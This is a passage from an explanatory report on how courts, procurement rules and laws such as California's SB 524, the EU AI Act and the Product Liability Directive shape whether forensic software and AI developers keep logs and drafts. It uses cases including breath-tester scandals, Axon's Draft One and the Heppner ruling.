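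After judges and prosecutors suspended use of the results again in 2021, the two sides agreed to appoint an ombudsman for disclosure and to record a calibration on video. The laboratory began updating the machines' software in October 2022, partly to prevent blank fields in the test records. Data from field tests and certifications now goes onto an online portal under the Massachusetts State Police Crime Laboratory's *Discovery Materials Policy for the Office of Alcohol Testing*.

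### Why laboratories changed more than machines

The Massachusetts judge could exclude the breath results until the laboratory changed, and the laboratory could make the changes without a supplier's agreement. There was no workaround like New Jersey's worksheets. Exclusion works best as pressure when the people who lose the evidence can also fix the problem.

The manufacturer, Draeger, kept its customers in both states. New Jersey bought the company's next model despite flaws in Draeger's source code. Massachusetts had a scandal centered on Draeger's machines, but trainees there still have to pass a test on the 9510, according to the Massachusetts State Police Crime Laboratory's *Breath Test Operator's Manual* (2026). The laboratory was at fault for the scandal, so there was little reason to punish Draeger. But a vendor that keeps its customers after a bad ruling has less reason to spend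 money avoiding another.

Procurement seems a more promising way to influence vendors than court rulings. If a state's contract requires access to the code, version histories and logs, the state can enforce those terms without first losing a case. The clause in Minnesota's contract helped drivers get access to the code more than general arguments about fairness had in other states. It would have helped more if it had required a usable electronic copy.

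### Why the pressure on AI developers is weaker

Lindsey Hallinan's case shows how pleas keep a machine from being examined. Her breath test showed 0.23%, nearly three times the limit, and her lawyer told her the case was unwinnable. She admitted to the facts within about six weeks of the police stopping her, years before anyone learned of the missing worksheets. Most criminal cases end in pleas and most civil cases settle, so an AI report may influence negotiations without a judge ever considering how it was produced.

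Discovering laboratory misconduct after a plea doesn't always undo the plea. In *Commonwealth v. Amber Ivy* (Massachusetts Appeals Court, 2024), a driver tried to withdraw an admission because of the laboratory's misconduct. The court refused because she had not shown a reasonable probability that she would have decided differently had she known about it.

When a challenge does reach a judge, the judge may leave it to the jury, as the federal appeals courts did with several objections to DNA software. The party using the software then keeps its evidence and has no reason to complain to the vendor. In England, where Parliament repealed section 69 without a replacement, a prosecutor usually has even less reason to ask a supplier for proof that its system worked.

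Another difficulty with general-purpose AI is that hardly any of its output reaches a court. People use the same model to write emails, plan holidays and fix code, so its developer will focus on what those customers want. If meeting courts' requirements became too burdensome, the developer could forbid customers to use the product for evidence, whereas a company that sells only to crime laboratories couldn't do that and stay in business.

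### Why a developer might prefer no log

In a lawsuit, the opposing side can demand any log that exists. In *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete, which it normally removed within 30 days. The order did not cover business customers whose contracts provided for no retention. OpenAI's general duty to keep new chats ended that September. In November, Wang ordered it to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

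The dispute was about copying newspaper articles, and the users were not parties to it. It showed developers that storing customers' conversations brings legal costs and privacy complaints unrelated to whether the output was right. It also gave customers a reason to choose a service that doesn't store their conversations.

In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected Heppner's claim that about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude were privileged. Heppner had created the documents after receiving a grand jury subpoena, and FBI agents seized them when they searched his home. Rakoff ruled that the documents were not protected by attorney–client privilege, which covers confidential communications with a lawyer, or by the work-product rule, which protects material prepared for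 a lawsuit. HSF Kramer's *New York Court Finds That Client Chats With Claude Are Not Privileged* (2026) notes that neither Rakoff nor the parties had found an earlier case on these questions.

The ruling leaves room for a different result when a lawyer directs the work. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* cites Rakoff's remark that under other circumstances Claude might arguably have acted like a trained professional assisting a lawyer. The comparison comes from *Kovel*, a 1961 case that extended privilege to an accountant helping a lawyer advise a client. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that business versions of AI tools that promise confidentiality may also fare better. It pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected AI-assisted work product.

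A company whose lawyers used an AI agent to analyze its ledgers would therefore have a stronger claim to privilege than Heppner did. It would probably lose much of that protection if it offered the agent's report at trial, because courts generally don't let a party use the favorable parts of an analysis while withholding the rest.

*Heppner* and the Massachusetts case are poor reasons to keep fewer records. Agents found the documents in Heppner's home, so it would have made no difference if Anthropic had kept no logs. The Massachusetts laboratory would have had nothing to withhold if it had thrown away its failed worksheets, but it had already lost three years of results because it had no written procedure.

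### The choice as an inequality

Leaving aside any law that requires records, a developer that cares only about money should keep a log if:

p × m × L > C + D

- p is the chance in a given year that somebody contests the output in court
- m is the chance that a missing record then gets the output excluded, when a good log would have saved it
- L is what the developer loses if that happens
- C is the yearly cost of logging
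- D is the expected harm from having to disclose the log

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real company:

| | Forensic software vendor | General AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| p | 50% | 100% |
| m | 20% | 20% |
| L | $5 million | $100,000 |
| **p × m × L** | **$500,000** | **$20,000** |
| C | $200,000 | $20 million |
| D | $100,000 | $10 million |
| **C + D** | **$300,000** | **$30 million** |
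| Keep a log? | Yes | No |

The general provider's output is more likely to be contested because the provider has so many users. But when a court excludes an answer, the customer loses the case, while the provider may lose a few subscriptions. Even if every missing record led to exclusion, the provider would spend $30 million to save only $100,000.

The forensic vendor's decision is closer. If judges treated more gaps as affecting the weight of evidence rather than its admissibility, and m fell below 12%, the log would no longer pay for itself. The vendor's incentive therefore depends on how strict judges are, as expected if court rulings influence how systems are built.

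The general provider could instead sell logging as an option, and each customer would decide whether it was worth buying. Suppose the company with the ledger report expects a 90% chance of a challenge, a 30% chance that the report would then fail without a log, and a $2 million loss if it did. The log has an expected value of $540,000 to the company and might cost $1,000. If the company ran the agent once and sees a 10% chance that the log contains something damaging, with $1 million at stake, the expected harm is $100,000. That is less than the expected benefit, so the company should keep the log.

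Now suppose the company plans to run the agent 20 times and show the jury only the most favorable report. The log would almost certainly be damaging. If the chance of damage is 90%, the expected harm is $900,000, and the company is better off without a log. An optional log is therefore least likely to exist in the cases where prosecutors most need one. Judges could change this by excluding such reports more often when there is no log. If m rose to 60%, the log would be worth $1.08 million, and the company would have to keep one or reconsider offering the report.

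## Laws that require records or penalise missing ones

Evidence rules apply only when somebody offers a system's output in court, often years after the system produced it. If nobody kept a log, the judge can exclude the output but can't recreate the log. Some laws require developers or users to keep records before any dispute arises. Others penalise a party in a later lawsuit for missing records.

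### Police reports without a first draft

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, sells a program called Draft One that uses a language model to write police reports from the cameras' audio. The draft contains bracketed gaps for details the audio didn't capture. The officer fills them in, corrects any mistakes, signs a statement that the report is accurate and often pastes the text into another company's records system.

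The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One's AI-written draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The log showed that the officer had requested a draft and signed for it, but not which words the AI had written. If a report described a suspect making a threatening gesture, the records didn't show whether the officer had added that or the AI had guessed it from the audio.

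Developers rarely admit openly that they left out a record because a court might ask for it, but an Axon product manager did so in a recorded discussion that EFF found. The manager said the company discarded drafts by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

Axon gave a different justification in Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. It said Draft One mirrors how police have long written reports, saving only the final version. EFF answers that an officer using a word processor is the only author, while Draft One adds a second. EFF has the better argument, because a court that finds a mistake in an ordinary report knows who made it. The missing draft matters less for anything the camera recorded, because defense lawyers can compare the report with the recording, and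 most for what only the officer could have noticed, such as a smell of alcohol.

### California requires the draft

California's governor signed a bill known as SB 524 on October 10, 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. It took effect on January 1, 2026. Under California's *Penal Code section 13663*, when police use AI to write a report, their agency must:

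- name the AI program in the report and state that AI wrote all or part of it
- have the officer sign to verify that the facts are correct
- keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the final report
- keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which footage it worked from

The law also provides that the AI's draft is not the officer's statement. This removes one of the better reasons for throwing drafts away, which is that a defense lawyer might quote an error in one as the officer's earlier, inconsistent account.

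These duties fall on police agencies, not on Axon, but agencies could not easily comply using Draft One as it was. When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that either Axon would have to change the product, or police would have to save the drafts themselves or stop using it. Axon changed the product, and its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a feature, scheduled for December 2025, that keeps the original drafts to support new legislation requiring agencies to do so. By contrast, years of litigation over New Jersey's breath testers led to corrected software, but the state never installed it.

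The new feature is off by default, and it saves only the first draft, not the officer's successive edits. Officers can also type or dictate extra details before the AI writes anything, and Axon does not store those details. If an officer types that the suspect reached for his waistband, that sentence could appear in the saved draft as if the AI had produced it from the audio, and the log would show only that the officer had added something. California's law doesn't clearly require agencies to keep these details. It requires them to record who used the AI and which footage it processed, but does not mention typed notes.

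Another setting deletes drafts when the footage they came from is deleted. A California agency that keeps reports longer than footage would break the law by using this setting, and Axon's guide advises such agencies to leave it off.

The law has not deterred every California police department from considering AI. The San Diego Police Department had barred officers from using AI to write reports, but in July 2026 it asked vendors for information about tools that do so. McWhinney (2026) reports in *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* that a contract would be worth an estimated $500,000 to $3 million.

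### When police disclose AI use but keep no draft

Utah's SB 180, also passed in 2025, requires less. According to EFF, reports written with the help of AI must carry a disclaimer, and officers must certify that they checked them. In Heber City, Utah, an AI draft described an officer turning into a frog because the camera had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) argues that such errors are the safest kind, since no one would believe them. A more dangerous draft would say that a suspect reached *into* his waistband when he had reached *toward* it. A disclaimer would not help a defense lawyer find out whether that word came from the officer or the AI.

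Two Arizona cases in November 2026 show the same weakness. In one, a state trooper arrested Anthony Quidera for allegedly driving drunk at over 100 miles an hour. The trooper's report ended with a note that a tool called Truleo AI had helped generate it and that all the facts came from the officer. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that court commissioner Daniel Fenzel released Quidera. Fenzel was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations, so he could not determine whether there was probable cause. The ruling did not end the case, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026).

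The second report came from Draft One. Fenzel found probable cause for two misdemeanors but gave the evidence limited weight because the report did not explain how much the AI had contributed. He rejected a felony charge for an unrelated reason: the report described no specific threat.

The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) says prosecutors responded by sending police a suggested disclaimer, which states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid". Officers could paste the same text into every report, so Fenzel could not use it to learn which allegations the AI had drafted in a particular case. It also seems to describe Draft One poorly, since Draft One writes the whole narrative. A California statute led the vendor to start saving drafts, whereas the first response to a court's doubts in Arizona was a disclaimer. These are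 early decisions by one commissioner, though, and police may ask vendors for more if other judges agree with him.

### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the developer to build the log. Three of its articles apply to "high-risk" systems:

- **Article 12** requires the system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- **Article 19** requires the developer to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.
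- **Article 26** requires an organization that uses the system to do the same with the logs under *its* control.

A developer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 12 requires logs to cover events that help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor how the system is working. For most systems, it does not list the specific events. Like the draft European logging standard, it is about safety and might not require records needed in a lawsuit.

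Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition searches by police. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. If police tried five photographs of a suspect and only the fifth produced a match, the log would have to show all five searches. It would only have to keep the fifth photograph, although a defense lawyer would want to see the other four as well.

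Other police uses on the high-risk list include lie detectors, software that evaluates the reliability of evidence, and some tools that profile people or predict whether they will offend. The term "reliability" may not cover DNA software, which estimates how strongly a sample points to a suspect, or a program that drafts police reports. In the courts, the list covers AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, but a tool is not included merely because one side's lawyers use it. The company's ledger agent would therefore probably not be high-risk, although it could be if prosecutors used it to judge whether the ledgers were reliable.

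These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to National Law Review, an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to December 2, 2027 for police systems and most others on the list. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2028. As adopted in 2024, the Act also exempts most systems already on the market unless their design is significantly changed, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A facial recognition system that European police buy today may therefore not have to meet Article 12 for years.

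### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products, including software, that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It does not require anyone to keep logs, but withholding one can make a defendant more likely to have to pay damages.

Suppose AI software in a gas boiler fails to shut off the burner, and the owner is injured. She would normally have to prove that the software was defective, which is hard to do from outside the company. Under Article 9, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, but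 without the evidence it withheld.

A manufacturer that never kept a log has none to disclose, so this presumption would not obviously apply. The directive gives the owner two other ways to have a defect presumed. The court can presume one if technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove and she shows that a defect is likely. It must presume one if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. According to the directive's preamble, failing to equip a product with legally required logging counts as breaking such a rule. A developer that ignored Article 12 could therefore face both a fine and a presumption of defect in an injury case.

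The directive has little to do with most AI evidence, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses, or property or data used only for work. If the ledger agent wrongly cleared a company of fraud, investors who lost money could not claim under the directive.

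Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, though judges should interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

### Deleting a log and never keeping one

In American civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic information. A court can act only if:

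1. the party should have preserved the information because it was in a lawsuit or expected one;
2. it lost the information by failing to take reasonable steps; and
3. nobody can restore or replace it.

If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to make up for that harm. The severe sanctions require proof that the party meant to deprive the other side of the information, and even gross carelessness is not enough. With that proof, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavorable to that party, dismiss the case or enter judgment against the party.

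A court applied this rule to Google in an antitrust suit over its app store. Google's internal chats were deleted after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on, and Google left that choice to employees even after it had a duty to preserve evidence. In 2023 the judge found that Google had intended to keep chats out of the litigation, and later told the jury it could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case.

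The chats existed for a day before Google lost them, but Rule 37(e) is much less useful when a record never existed. Suppose investors sue the company in the ledger report example. If it runs the agent 20 times and deletes the logs of the runs that found fraud, it risks severe sanctions. If it switches logging off before the first run, it has arguably lost nothing, because the rule applies to information that a party failed to preserve and does not require anyone to create it. A judge might still be suspicious of the timing, but developers who know the rule have a slight reason to build agents that record less.

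Prompts that an AI service stores for a few weeks and then deletes are more like Google's chats, because they did exist.

### Which law gives developers the strongest reason

California's law is currently the most effective of these at influencing companies that sell to police, even though section 13663 contains no penalty, because an agency that must keep first drafts has little use for a product that can't save them. Axon's guide gives the legislation as the reason for the feature, which is unusually good evidence that the legislation prompted it. But the resulting record is roughly what legislators asked for, a first draft and a short list of facts about it, and a court would want far more from an AI agent.

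From December 2027, Article 12 should give developers of high-risk systems a stronger reason to keep logs. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. A 10% chance of that fine would roughly justify the $30 million a year that logging cost the general AI provider in the earlier illustration. Regulators may rarely impose the maximum, and the company could avoid the duty by not offering its model for high-risk uses. If a police force then adapted the model to evaluate evidence, the Act could treat the force as the developer and make it responsible for the logging.

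Critics of the Act think it already demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to excessive demands on high-risk systems and calls the recent changes "more cosmetic than real". Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for overall compliance for each of some high-risk systems. That is a serious expense for a small firm with one customer, but recording an agent's steps takes very little computing, so cost is a better argument against the Act's paperwork as a whole than against its logging requirements.

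Privacy is a stronger objection, because a facial recognition log records whom the police searched for, including people who turned out to be innocent, and keeping it longer gives more people a chance to misuse it. But if the log is deleted after six months, a defendant charged a year later could have nothing to examine. It would be better to keep the log but encrypt it until a judge allows access.

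Saving the first draft of a police report adds less risk, because the agency already has the footage, which usually reveals far more. Vendors' use of the material is the greater concern. California bars them from selling or sharing it, but lets them access processed data for "accuracy improvement, or system refinement", which could cover much of product development.
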